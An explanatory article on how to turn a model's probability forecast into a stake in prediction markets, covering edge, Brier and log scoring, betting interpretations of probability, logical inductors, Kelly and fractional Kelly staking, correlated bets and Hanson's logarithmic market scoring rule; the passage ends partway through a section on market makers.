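# Turning Model Forecasts into Stakes in Prediction Markets and Logical Inductors

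## Why a forecast does not yet say what to bet

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on uncertain events, typically elections, sports results and interest-rate decisions. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People can buy and sell the contract at any agreed price between $0 and $1 until settlement, when the outcome becomes final and the contract pays out.

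Statistical models, language models and scientific theories deal with the same sort of events as markets, but they output probabilities rather than orders to buy or sell. A probability alone does not determine an order, so anyone using a model to trade also needs a rule for choosing the order. Several such rules exist, and they can produce very different positions from the same forecast. Some will eventually bankrupt a bettor whose probabilities are perfectly correct.

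### Contract, price and edge

Suppose a model gives a probability of p = 0.70 that a central bank will cut its interest rate at its next meeting. A contract on the cut has a price of q = $0.50. The bettor who has the model has a bankroll, the total money available for betting, of $100.

A contract costs $0.50 and pays $1 if the cut comes and nothing otherwise, so the buyer either gains or loses $0.50. A seller collects $0.50 now and owes $1 if the cut comes, so selling at price q risks 1 − q per contract. The position is the number of contracts held, with a minus sign for contracts sold, and the stake is the money at risk. A bettor who buys 40 contracts at $0.50 has a position of 40 and a stake of $20.

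A contract that pays $1 with probability p is worth p dollars on average, so its price can be compared directly with a probability. In an exercise from the textbook chapter *Probabilism*, someone who believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain can pay £0.70 for a bet that returns £1 if it does. The expected gain is 0.8 × £0.30 − 0.2 × £0.70 = £0.10, which equals the difference between the belief and the price. This difference, p − q, is the edge. For the interest-rate contract the edge is 0.20, so each contract bought has an expected profit of twenty cents if the model is right.

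### One side, many sizes

The expected profit on n contracts is n(p − q). When the forecast p is above the price q, this is positive for a buyer and negative for a seller, so the forecast determines which side to take but not how many contracts to trade.

| Contracts bought | Stake | Result if the cut comes | Result if it does not | Expected profit if 0.70 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | +$5 | −$5 | +$2 |
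| 50 | $25 | +$25 | −$25 | +$10 |
| 200 | $100 | +$100 | −$100 | +$40 |

Expected profit grows in proportion to the position, so a bettor who cares only about expected profit will choose the bottom row and accept a 30% chance of ending with nothing. Few people would do that with all the money they have. But for somebody with $100,000, the same 200 contracts put only a thousandth of the bankroll at risk, and the bet looks too small.

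The table also uses the model's 0.70 forecast without adjustment. The price is evidence too, since other people have put money behind it, and a bettor who has seen the model fail may want to move the forecast toward the price. If the model's forecast p gets weight w and the price q gets the rest, the working forecast becomes q + w(p − q) and the edge shrinks to w(p − q). Half weight gives a forecast of 0.60 and an edge of 0.10. Any positive weight on the model still favors buying, so this adjustment changes only how much to buy.

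Trading costs reduce the edge and can eliminate it. Suppose the model's forecast is 0.70 and the market price is $0.50, an edge of 0.20. If the cheapest seller wants $0.53 and the exchange charges two cents per contract, the edge falls to 0.15. With a forecast of 0.52, the same costs would eliminate the edge, and the sensible position would be zero. The value of a bet also depends on when it settles. Before costs, an expected gain of $0.20 on an outlay of $0.50 is a 40% return, which is extraordinary over a week. Over four years it is a little under 9% a year, and the money can't be used for other bets during that time.

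Two people can therefore accept the same forecast and face the same price, yet one can buy 10 contracts and the other 80 without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### Grading a forecast without betting on it

A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known, without considering bet sizes. The rule is proper if forecasters expect their best grade when they report what they truly believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected grade. The two best-known examples are the quadratic, or Brier, score and the logarithmic score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the field, traces the first to a 1950 paper by Brier and the second to a 1952 paper by Good.

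The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is based on the squared error, (p − o)². The logarithmic score is based on −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Both are penalties, so we reverse their signs to make higher scores better. The score gap is then the forecast's score minus the market price's score on the same question, which is positive when the forecast did better.

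| | Cut comes | No cut | Expected if 0.70 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, forecast 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Brier score, price 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Score gap, Brier** | +0.16 | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| Logarithmic score, forecast 0.70 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Logarithmic score, price 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| **Score gap, logarithmic** | +0.336 | −0.511 | +0.082 |

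Under these rules, honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty. If the true probability is t and the forecaster reports r, the expected Brier penalty is t(1 − t) + (r − t)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when r = t. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, calls this property the strict propriety of the Brier score. In the example, the price is expected to score worse than the true probability by (0.50 − 0.70)² = 0.04, the square of the edge. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a comparison of weather models, notes that the logarithmic score splits in a similar way into the entropy of the event, which measures how unpredictable it is (0.611 here), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reported probability is from the true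 one (0.082 for the price).

The Brier and logarithmic rules favor the same forecaster here, but they do not always penalize an error equally. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not happen scores −0.98 under the Brier rule, which can never go below −1, and −4.61 under the logarithmic rule, which has no lower limit.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about either forecaster. Even if 0.70 is exactly right, the model scores worse than the price in the 30% of cases in which no cut comes. Benchmarks therefore average scores over many questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes one such benchmark, Prophet Arena, which grades language models by their average Brier score.

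A forecast's score is the same whether the bettor bought 200 contracts or none, because it measures only the forecast. Profit also depends on the size of the position. *Foresight Arena* points out that a trader can increase profit by taking aggressive positions on near-certain events, whatever the quality of the predictions. A score can be turned into a position, but this requires a separate construction.

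### Probability as a betting rate

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently defined probability through betting in the 1920s, but this definition does not close the gap between the two. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, after his death. De Finetti published first, in 1930. He defined a person's probability for an event as the rate p at which they would exchange a sum S that depends on the event for the certain sum pS. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains a degree of belief of 0.70 as the price at which one would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens.

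Donald Gillies's chapter *The subjective theory* describes how to measure belief with a bet. A psychologist, Ms A, wants to know how strongly Mr B believes in some event. Mr B names a betting rate. Ms A then chooses the sum S, which can be positive, so that Mr B is betting on the event, or negative, so that he is betting against it. Because Mr B doesn't know which she will choose, he has no reason to set the rate too high or too low. A share dealer faces the same situation when he must quote one price before learning whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

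In the running example, Mr B believes in the event to degree 0.70 and names 0.70 as his price. Ms A then chooses S, so Mr B does not control the size of the bet. If she sets S at $10, he pays $7 for a claim to $10 if the event happens; if she sets it at −$10, he receives $7 and owes $10 if the event happens. By his own estimate, his expected gain is zero in both cases, and it would still be zero at $10,000. Since no size is better than any other at a fair price, the price cannot determine how much to bet.

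De Finetti and Ramsey both saw that large sums would distort the measurement of belief. To use an example from *The subjective theory*, it is unreasonable for a man whose entire savings are £500 to bet all of it on tomorrow's rain. The odds he accepts will reflect his finances as well as his view of the weather. De Finetti proposed keeping the sums small. Ramsey objected that people do not bother about trifles, and preferred to measure stakes in utility, the value an outcome has for the person, rather than in money. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's statement of the betting interpretation assumes that the ratio of price to prize is constant across all the bets an agent finds fair on a given proposition. This is reasonable when the aim is to infer a belief from a bet, but it leaves out the facts about money and risk that a bettor needs in order to choose a stake.

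A market also reverses the psychologist's arrangement, because the price is already set at 0.50 and the believer must choose the size of the bet. The betting interpretation implies only that someone with a belief of 0.70 should be glad to buy a little at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for agents whose buying price is lower than their selling price because their probability is imprecise. Someone who would buy only below 0.45 and sell only above 0.80 would not trade at 0.50.

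When two friends with different probabilities want to bet against each other without a market, their probabilities also don't determine how much each should stake. Scott Garrabrant's *even odds* derives a bet for them that is fair and gives neither a reason to lie. In its opening story, one party puts down $13.28 and the other $2.72. Besides the two probabilities, the algorithm needs the maximum that people are willing to bet.

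### Theories that predict and traders that bet

Ramsey and de Finetti also used betting rates to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone whose rates violate these laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. But only a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of every fact can be safe from all Dutch books. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) weakened this demand so that a computer program could meet it. They treat each mathematical sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and a reasoner's probabilities as the prices of these shares. One such sentence is "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", which a reasoner may be unsure of because it hasn't yet done the calculation. Over time, a slow deductive process proves more theorems, revealing which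 shares were good purchases. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can produce in a reasonable (polynomial) time earns unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. The paper proves that a program can compute such prices, although far too slowly for practical use.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed this market as a starting point for a formal account of science, with traders in the role of theories. Like a theory, a trader can specialise, and it need not take a position on every sentence, just as a theory of tides need not predict elections. But Ngo also noticed that traders have to bet without necessarily basing their bets on predictions, whereas theories have to make predictions, and no standard method exists for translating those into bets.

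Ngo's example of betting without a prediction is a simple program that looks for inconsistent prices. Suppose the contract on A costs $0.40 and the contract on "A or B" costs $0.35. The program sells the first, buys the second and keeps five cents. If A is true, the second contract pays the dollar the program owes on the first. If only B is true, the program collects a dollar and owes nothing. If neither is true, it owes nothing and keeps the five cents. It makes money in every case without estimating how likely A or B is, and no forecast could be recovered from its trades.

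Ngo expects a different kind of trader to win the most in the long run, one that contains a model with insights the others lack and bets on that model being right. Such a trader still faces the bettor's problem with the 0.70, because it could convert the same model into bets in many ways. Ngo would like a proof that almost all the wealth ends up with traders who use one particular kind of strategy, and mentions Kelly betting as a candidate. Kelly betting chooses the stake that makes a bankroll grow fastest if the forecast is right.

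## Kelly staking: sizing a bet to maximize growth

Staking the whole bankroll maximizes expected profit, but it becomes far more dangerous when repeated. Suppose the forecast of 0.70 is correct and the price is $0.50 every time. Ten such bets turn $100 into $102,400 if all ten win, and into nothing if any loses. The average result is about $2,900, but more than 97% of people who bet this way end up with nothing.

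Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him baseball results before they become common knowledge, while he can still bet at even money. He should bet everything each time if the wire is never wrong, but if it is sometimes wrong, doing so will eventually leave him broke. Kelly therefore had him stake the same fraction of his capital on every game, and asked which fraction makes the capital grow fastest. A gambler whose wire is right 70% of the time is in the same position as the bettor with a forecast of 0.70 and a price of $0.50.

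### Deriving the stake

Let f be the fraction of the bankroll that goes on contracts at price q. Each dollar of bankroll then becomes 1 + f(1 − q)/q if the event happens and 1 − f if it does not. Over a series of bets these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm per bet settles down to its expected value, which is the growth rate:

g(f) = p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

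At the maximum the derivative is zero, which means that p(1 − q)/(q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f* = (p − q)/(1 − q)

When the forecast is below the price, the bettor sells instead, and the same calculation gives (q − p)/q as the fraction of the bankroll to risk. For the interest-rate contract, the Kelly stake is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40 of the bankroll, or $40, which buys 80 contracts. The bettor ends with $140 after a win or $60 after a loss.

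Putting f* back into the growth formula simplifies it. The bankroll grows by a factor of p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not, so the growth rate is

g(f*) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This growth rate is the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between forecast and price. In the example it is 0.082 per bet, which is also the expected gap in logarithmic score between the forecast and the price. The logarithm of the bankroll also changes by exactly the score gap on each outcome, rising by ln 1.4 = 0.336 after a win and falling by 0.511 after a loss, so a Kelly bettor's log wealth is a running total of these gaps.

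A growth rate of 0.082 means the bankroll typically grows by about 8.6% per bet. Seventy wins in a hundred bets would turn $100 into roughly $374,000. Kelly used logarithms to base 2, which makes the rate 0.119 bits per bet. He showed that this equals the rate at which the wire transmits information.

He also proved that a gambler who uses this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction and stay ahead. He left open whether a strategy with a varying fraction could do better, and Leo Breiman proved more general results in 1961. The argument assumes that the gambler can reinvest his winnings. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, because his gains add up instead of compounding.

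### More than two outcomes

Suppose that exactly one of several outcomes must happen and that their prices add up to $1. A Kelly bettor who gives outcome i probability p_i then spends that share of the bankroll on it, whatever its price q_i. The price still determines how many contracts the money buys, so the bankroll is multiplied by p_i/q_i if outcome i happens.

This rule leads to the same position as the binary formula, although it looks different. In the running example, it spends $70 on 140 contracts that pay if the cut comes and $30 on 60 contracts that pay if it does not. Pairing 60 contracts of each type is the same as holding $60 in cash, because each pair costs $1 and is certain to pay $1. The remaining 80 contracts cost $40. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan et al., 2026) makes the same reduction and gives a three-outcome case in which Kelly betting loses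 money even though the bettor's forecast has a better Brier score than the price.

At a racetrack the prices add up to more than $1, because the track keeps part of the money. Buying every outcome is then no longer equivalent to holding cash, so the gambler has to leave some money unspent instead. Kelly's procedure ranks the outcomes by p_i/q_i, from highest to lowest, and adds them to the list of bets one at a time as long as the next ratio exceeds (1 − P)/(1 − Q), where P and Q are the total forecast and total price of the outcomes already on the list. The gambler keeps a share b in cash, equal to (1 − P)/(1 − Q) for the finished list, and stakes p_i − bq_i on each listed outcome.

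With forecasts of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 and prices of $0.32, $0.21 and $0.52, the procedure keeps about 64% in cash and stakes 30% on the first outcome and nearly 7% on the second. The second outcome's price is higher than its forecast, so someone comparing forecasts with prices one contract at a time would not bet on it. The bet works as insurance because it pays in a case where the main bet loses, and it raises the growth rate from 0.069 to 0.079.

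### When the forecast is wrong

The derivation treats the forecast as the true probability. Suppose instead that the true probability of a cut is 0.55. The bet is still on the right side, because the contract is worth more than its $0.50 price, but the forecast overstated the edge.

| Stake | Share of bankroll | Growth per bet if 0.70 is true | Growth per bet if 0.55 is true | $100 after 55 wins in 100 bets |
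|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 10% | +0.035 | +0.005 | $165 |
| Half Kelly | 20% | +0.061 | about 0 | $99 |
| Full Kelly | 40% | +0.082 | −0.045 | $1 |
| Double Kelly | 80% | −0.071 | −0.401 | almost nothing |

Full Kelly loses nearly everything here despite a positive expected profit on every bet. With a bankroll of $100, buying eighty contracts with a true edge of 0.05 earns $4 on average. But a few very lucky bettors account for that average, while the typical bankroll shrinks by more than 4% per bet. Quarter Kelly does best in this table because it stakes 10%, the Kelly stake for a forecast of 0.55. Half Kelly only breaks even because staking about twice the correct amount gives roughly zero growth when edges are small.

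*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a betting benchmark for language models, gives the general formula for a bettor who stakes full Kelly on a mistaken forecast. Growth equals the relative entropy from the truth to the price minus the relative entropy from the truth to the forecast. In the example this is 0.005 − 0.050 = −0.045. Wealth grows only if the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is by this measure, so a bettor on the right side of the price can still lose money. At a price of $0.50, a bettor who stakes full Kelly on 0.70 needs a true probability of at least 0.603 to avoid losing wealth over time.

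Errors in the probability and errors in the stake have different effects. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (Meister, 2024) analyzes both in a double-or-nothing game. Near the optimum, a stake that is off by a fraction ε of the bankroll lowers growth by about ε²/(8p(1 − p)). The paper prints 4 instead of 8, which omits the factor of one half in the Taylor expansion. With a true probability p of 0.70, staking 30% instead of the optimal 40% lowers growth by only about 0.006 from its maximum of 0.082.

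Meister studies errors in the odds through the chance of missing a wealth target after N bets. This chance falls roughly like e^(−ND), where D is the relative entropy between the share of wins needed to reach the target and the true probability. A small error in the probability changes D by a proportional amount. Someone who stakes 40% of their wealth on each bet needs at least 61 wins in 100 even-money bets to finish ahead. The chance of falling short is about 2% if the true probability of winning each bet is 0.70, 17% if it is 0.65 and 87% if it is 0.55.

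Meister's two results are not directly comparable, because one measures growth and the other measures the chance of missing a target. But once the stake is fixed, the growth rate is also linear in the true probability. At a 40% stake, each percentage-point drop in the true probability lowers growth by about 0.0085. A bettor can round the Kelly stake but needs to be careful about the forecast behind it.

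### Staking a fraction

Many practitioners stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, a practice called fractional Kelly. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, used it to reduce the effect of estimation error. He also combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probabilities are only estimates.

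Moving a forecast toward the price and staking a fraction of Kelly turn out to be the same operation. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, a study of markets made up of such bettors, show this with a line of algebra. If λ is the fraction, then

λ(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p′ − q)/(1 − q), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q

So half Kelly on a forecast of 0.70 is full Kelly on 0.60, and quarter Kelly is full Kelly on 0.55.

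Beygelzimer and colleagues interpret λ as the bettor's confidence relative to the market's. If the bettor's belief rests on t independent observations and the bettor thinks the market price rests on t′, then λ = t/(t + t′) under a standard Bayesian model. Someone who has 20 comparable cases and thinks the price reflects 60 should stake a quarter of the Kelly amount. They also note that if everybody is rational, the price already reflects each trader's information, so λ should be zero and nobody should trade. A bettor who uses a positive λ is therefore claiming to know something that the price doesn't reflect.

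Because the two adjustments are the same, a bettor can easily make the correction twice. A bettor who distrusts the 0.70, lowers it to 0.60 and then stakes half Kelly to be safe is staking 10% of the bankroll, a quarter of the original Kelly stake. Doubt about the model justifies only one of the two cuts, though a very risk-averse bettor may want both. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) likewise treats the fraction and the correction to the estimate as one decision. Its fraction is s²/(s² + τ²), the factor by which a Bayesian would shrink a noisy estimate when true edges have variance s² and the noise has variance τ². If the two variances are equal, the best fraction is one half, and full Kelly on the raw estimate has an expected growth of zero.

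### Noisy forecasts and calibrated ones

Noisy forecasts call for a smaller stake, even if the model is right on average. Suppose the true probability is always 0.70, but the model gives 0.50 half the time and 0.90 the other half. At a price of $0.50, full Kelly stakes nothing on the low forecasts and 80% on the high ones. Growth is zero after a low forecast and −0.071 after a high one, so the bettor loses money over time. Half Kelly also stakes nothing on the low forecasts, but it stakes 40% on the high ones, where growth is 0.082. The model is too high as often as it is too low, but staking too much reduces growth more than staking too little by the same amount.

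*Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) showed that estimation error calls for smaller stakes, and found that the reduced stakes did better than full Kelly in a simulation and on tennis betting data. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* reproduces the calculation for a true probability of 0.70 and even odds. The bettor's estimates follow a beta distribution around 0.70, and the bettor stakes a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount for each estimate. The best fraction is about half Kelly when the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.20, and close to full Kelly when the standard deviation is 0.05.

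The blog post *Never Go Full Kelly* turns this into a rule of thumb, which is to stake the fraction 1 − 1/(1 + R²), where R is the edge divided by the standard deviation of the estimate. An edge of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives one half, which agrees with Morse's plot. The drawback is that the bettor knows only the estimated edge, which is likely to be too large when it looks most attractive.

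Abram, a commenter on the post, objected that a good Bayesian who wants to maximize expected log wealth has no reason to stake less than full Kelly, because their probability already accounts for all the uncertainty and is all that matters for a single bet. The post's author replied that the two of them were averaging over different things. Baker and McHale hold the true probability fixed and let the estimate vary around it, while the Bayesian holds the estimate fixed and averages over what the truth might be.

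The noisy model above shows how both calculations can be correct. When it gives 0.90, the event happens only 70% of the time, so a well-informed Bayesian would correct the forecast to 0.70 and can then stake full Kelly. Calibration in the usual sense isn't enough to justify full Kelly, though. A forecaster who always gives 0.50 for events that happen half the time is perfectly calibrated, but will lose heavily against a market whose prices separate the likely events from the unlikely ones. Full Kelly requires forecasts that are calibrated at each market price, so that when the model gives 0.70 and the price is $0.50, the event happens 70% of the time. A bettor can check this only with a long record of forecasts and prices together, and few people have one. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) still describes the losses from estimation error as an open issue,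 and proposes mixing two Kelly portfolios.

### Is growth the right goal?

Under full Kelly, a bettor's wealth can swing sharply even when the probabilities are exactly right. In the running example, two losses in a row cut $100 to $36. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a 1986 simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets. Each bet has an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar, and the chances of winning range from 19% to 57%. The bettor knows these figures exactly.

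| Outcome over 1,000 runs | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Half Kelly gives up most of the fortunes in exchange for fewer and smaller losses. Whether that is better depends on what the bettor wants, and the economist Paul Samuelson argued against the Kelly rule for years on this basis. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, which first appeared in 1979, Samuelson (2011) conceded that over many bets the log maximizer will almost certainly beat "me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he saw no reason to give up those tastes in order to end up richer.

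In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors who value wealth w differently. Tom's utility is the square root of w, Dick's is log w and Harriet's is −1/w. If each has $100, believes the 0.70 forecast and can buy contracts at $0.50, Tom should stake about $69, Dick $40 and Harriet $21. Dick's stake is the Kelly bet, and Harriet's is close to half Kelly. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* places such preferences on a single scale. At one end, the bettor maximizes the worst-case outcome. Log wealth lies between that and expected profit, and from expected profit onward the bettor puts everything on one horse.

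Tom, Dick and Harriet should still stake different fractions when they make the bet many times. If the bets are independent and each person wants to maximize the expected utility of wealth on a fixed retirement date, each should keep the same fraction throughout, however many bets there are. Harriet would be worse off by her own standards if she copied Dick, even over ten thousand bets.

Kelly anticipated part of this when he wrote that his use of the logarithm had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. The logarithm appears because gains multiply from bet to bet, so their logarithms add. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* makes the same argument about Daniel Bernoulli, who had proposed logarithmic utility to describe how people value money. It argues that Bernoulli had unknowingly written down the growth rate of one person's wealth over time.

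This explains why a growth rate involves a logarithm, but it doesn't show that everyone should maximize growth. Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct, and quotes Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory, on when the Kelly rule suits someone like Harriet. As the game gets longer, the rule approaches her best strategy if she cares about the growth rate she achieves, but not if she cares about her final wealth. A fund with no end date may reasonably care about growth, while someone who needs the money in three years may not.

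Markowitz also concluded that a cautious person has no reason to stake more than Kelly, because doing so brings larger swings and lower long-run growth. Tom stakes more only because he likes a small chance of great wealth more than Dick does. Such differences in preference also help explain why, as *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) notes, critics have called Kelly betting both too aggressive and too conservative.

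### Several bets open at once

The binary formula assumes that one bet settles before the next begins. A bettor in a prediction market may hold dozens of contracts at once, and Kelly staking then depends on the logarithm of total wealth in each combination of outcomes.

Suppose two central banks each have a 0.70 chance of cutting rates, and both contracts cost $0.50. Staking the usual 40% on each would put 80% of the bankroll at risk. Let A be the probability that the bets both win or both lose. By symmetry the stakes are equal, and staking a fraction 0.20/A of the bankroll on each contract maximizes expected log wealth.

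| How the two cuts are related | A | Stake on each | Total stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.58 | 34% | 69% |
| Both come 60% of the time, neither 20% | 0.80 | 25% | 50% |
| Always the same result | 1.00 | 20% | 40% |

If the two banks always act together, the contracts are one bet, and the total stake is the ordinary 40%. A bettor who missed this and staked 40% on each would be betting double Kelly, and the bankroll would shrink at a rate of 0.071 even though both forecasts were exactly right. Separate outcomes can also be linked through the model. If a model overestimates the chance of rate cuts everywhere, its bets on twenty countries will tend to underperform together, so the bettor should treat them as correlated.

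Kelly stakes quickly become harder to calculate as the number of contracts grows. Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, point out that N yes-or-no bets have 2^N combinations of outcomes and in general no closed formula for the best stakes. Direct calculation works up to about 24 bets. For independent bets, they rewrite the expected logarithm as an integral whose computing time grows only in proportion to N, which makes hundreds of bets manageable. This does not help with contracts that share a common cause, because they are not independent.

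*Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics* (2026) finds that when edges are small, each stake on simultaneous independent bets needs to shrink only by the order of the edge cubed. It also shows that no reduction is needed if the market sells combination tickets, which pay only when several events all happen. With these tickets, the bettor can reproduce exactly the wealth that would come from placing the bets one after another. Correlation between successive bets is easier to handle. *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) considers races in which the last winner affects the next race, and the Kelly bettor uses the probabilities conditional on that winner.

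A bettor may already hold contracts on an event when the price moves. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) extends the Kelly formula to this case by including the payout from the existing position. In the running example, the bettor has $60 in cash and 80 contracts. At a price of $0.50, the extended formula gives a further stake of zero because 80 contracts is already the Kelly stake. If the price rises to $0.60 and the forecast stays at 0.70, the bettor should sell 35 contracts, even though the price is still below the forecast. The bankroll is now worth $108, but the edge has fallen to 0.10, so the Kelly stake is a quarter of the bankroll, or 45 contracts.

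## Stakes derived from scoring rules

A Kelly bettor's log wealth changes by the difference in logarithmic score between the forecast and the price. Some markets pay traders this difference in dollars. In these markets, the amount a profit-maximizing trader buys depends on the forecast, the price and one number chosen by the operator, but not on the trader's bankroll.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

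Robin Hanson designed markets based on scoring rules to fix two problems. An organization can pay an expert for a probability using a proper scoring rule, but if it pays ten experts, it gets ten different answers and no agreed way to combine them. A betting market produces a single price, but it needs people willing to bet against each other. If one person knows something about an event and all the others know that they themselves know nothing, nobody will bet against that person.

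Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed keeping one current probability that anyone can change at any time. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. The trader's profit is the difference, which can be negative, so the trader has to deposit the largest possible loss in advance. The trader cannot affect the old probability's score, so they maximize expected profit by maximizing the expected score of the new one. Under a proper scoring rule, they do this by entering their true belief.

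Each trader in effect pays off the previous one. Suppose the rule pays 100 times the logarithmic score in dollars, one trader moves the probability of a rate cut from 0.50 to 0.70, and a second moves it back to 0.60. If the rate is cut, the first gains $33.65 and the second loses $15.42. The operator pays the difference, $18.23, which is what a single move from 0.50 to 0.60 would cost. The operator's bill therefore depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade in between.

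The same market can also run as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it by formula as people trade. The logarithmic version is known as the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. If traders hold x₁ contracts that pay if the cut comes and x₀ that pay if it does not, the total they have paid is, up to a constant,

C = b ln(e^(x₁/b) + e^(x₀/b))

An order costs the amount by which it changes C. The current price of the first contract is the rate at which C rises as x₁ rises:

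q = e^(x₁/b) / (e^(x₁/b) + e^(x₀/b))

The operator chooses the liquidity parameter b. These equations imply that a trader who wants to raise the price from q to p must buy b[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] contracts, at a total cost of b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With b = 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 takes 84.7 contracts and costs $51.08. If the cut comes, the contracts pay $84.73 and the trader makes $33.65; if it does not, the trader loses the $51.08. The gain and loss are 100 times the logarithmic score gaps of +0.336 and −0.511 from the running example. If the forecast of 0.70 is right, the expected profit is $8.23.

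The average price is about $0.603 per contract, so the trade makes money on average only if the true probability is above 0.603. A full Kelly bettor with the same forecast has positive long-run growth only above the same threshold, because both break even when the forecast and the price have equal expected logarithmic scores.

### What the operator pays for

The market maker loses money when traders move the price toward the correct answer. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combination bets, gives the loss as b times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the winning outcome's closing price to its opening price. A price can't go above $1, so if the winning outcome opens at $0.50, the market maker can lose at most b ln 2, or $69.31 when b is 100. If N outcomes start at equal prices, the limit is b ln N.

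An operator who has an opinion about an event's probability can save money by opening the market at that probability. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that the operator's expected cost is then at most b times the entropy of their belief. For an event the operator thinks has a 10% chance, this bound is $32.51 at b = 100, although the loss could reach $230 if the event happens.

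This subsidy also gives people a reason to trade. In an ordinary market one trader's gain is another's loss, so rational traders who only want to make money should suspect anyone who offers them a bet. The market maker's expected loss makes trading profitable for traders as a group.

A larger b makes the market deeper but more expensive to run. At a price of 0.50 and b = 100, buying four contracts raises the price by about one cent. If b is too small, a few contracts move the price sharply, and if it is too large, even heavy trading barely moves it. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call setting b "more art than science" and describe a modified rule that increases b as trading grows. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026) uses machine learning to adjust liquidity.

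The operator can't avoid the trade-off between depth and maximum loss by choosing a different formula. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) proves that, for a given maximum loss, no market maker can be deeper than another at every price. It also derives the smallest possible maximum loss for a guaranteed minimum depth. This loss is $50 for a two-outcome market in which moving the price by a cent always takes at least four contracts. A market maker based on the Brier score achieves this minimum because its price rises linearly with the number of contracts bought. In that market, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 takes 80 contracts and costs $48.

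### Why traders stop short of their forecast

In an LMSR with b = 100 and a price of 0.50, a trader who forecasts 0.70 will move the price to 0.70 only if they can afford to lose $51.08 and care only about expected profit. Most people fail at least one of these conditions and will stop earlier. The table shows what four traders with this forecast would do in this market.

| Trader | Contracts bought | Final price | Result if the cut comes | Result if it does not |
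|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected profit | 84.7 | 0.700 | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| The same, with only $20 | 36.7 | 0.591 | +$16.66 | −$20.00 |
| Constant risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar | 42.4 | 0.604 | +$18.95 | −$23.41 |
| Kelly bettor with $100 | 41.6 | 0.602 | +$18.64 | −$22.94 |

The second trader runs out of money at 0.591. Another trader with the same forecast would need a further $31.08 to move the price from there to 0.70. Under the LMSR, two traders with the same forecast move the price as far as one trader with their combined budget. Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015), in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, call this property budget additivity and show that the LMSR has it even when there are more than two outcomes, but that market makers based on the Brier score do not always have it.

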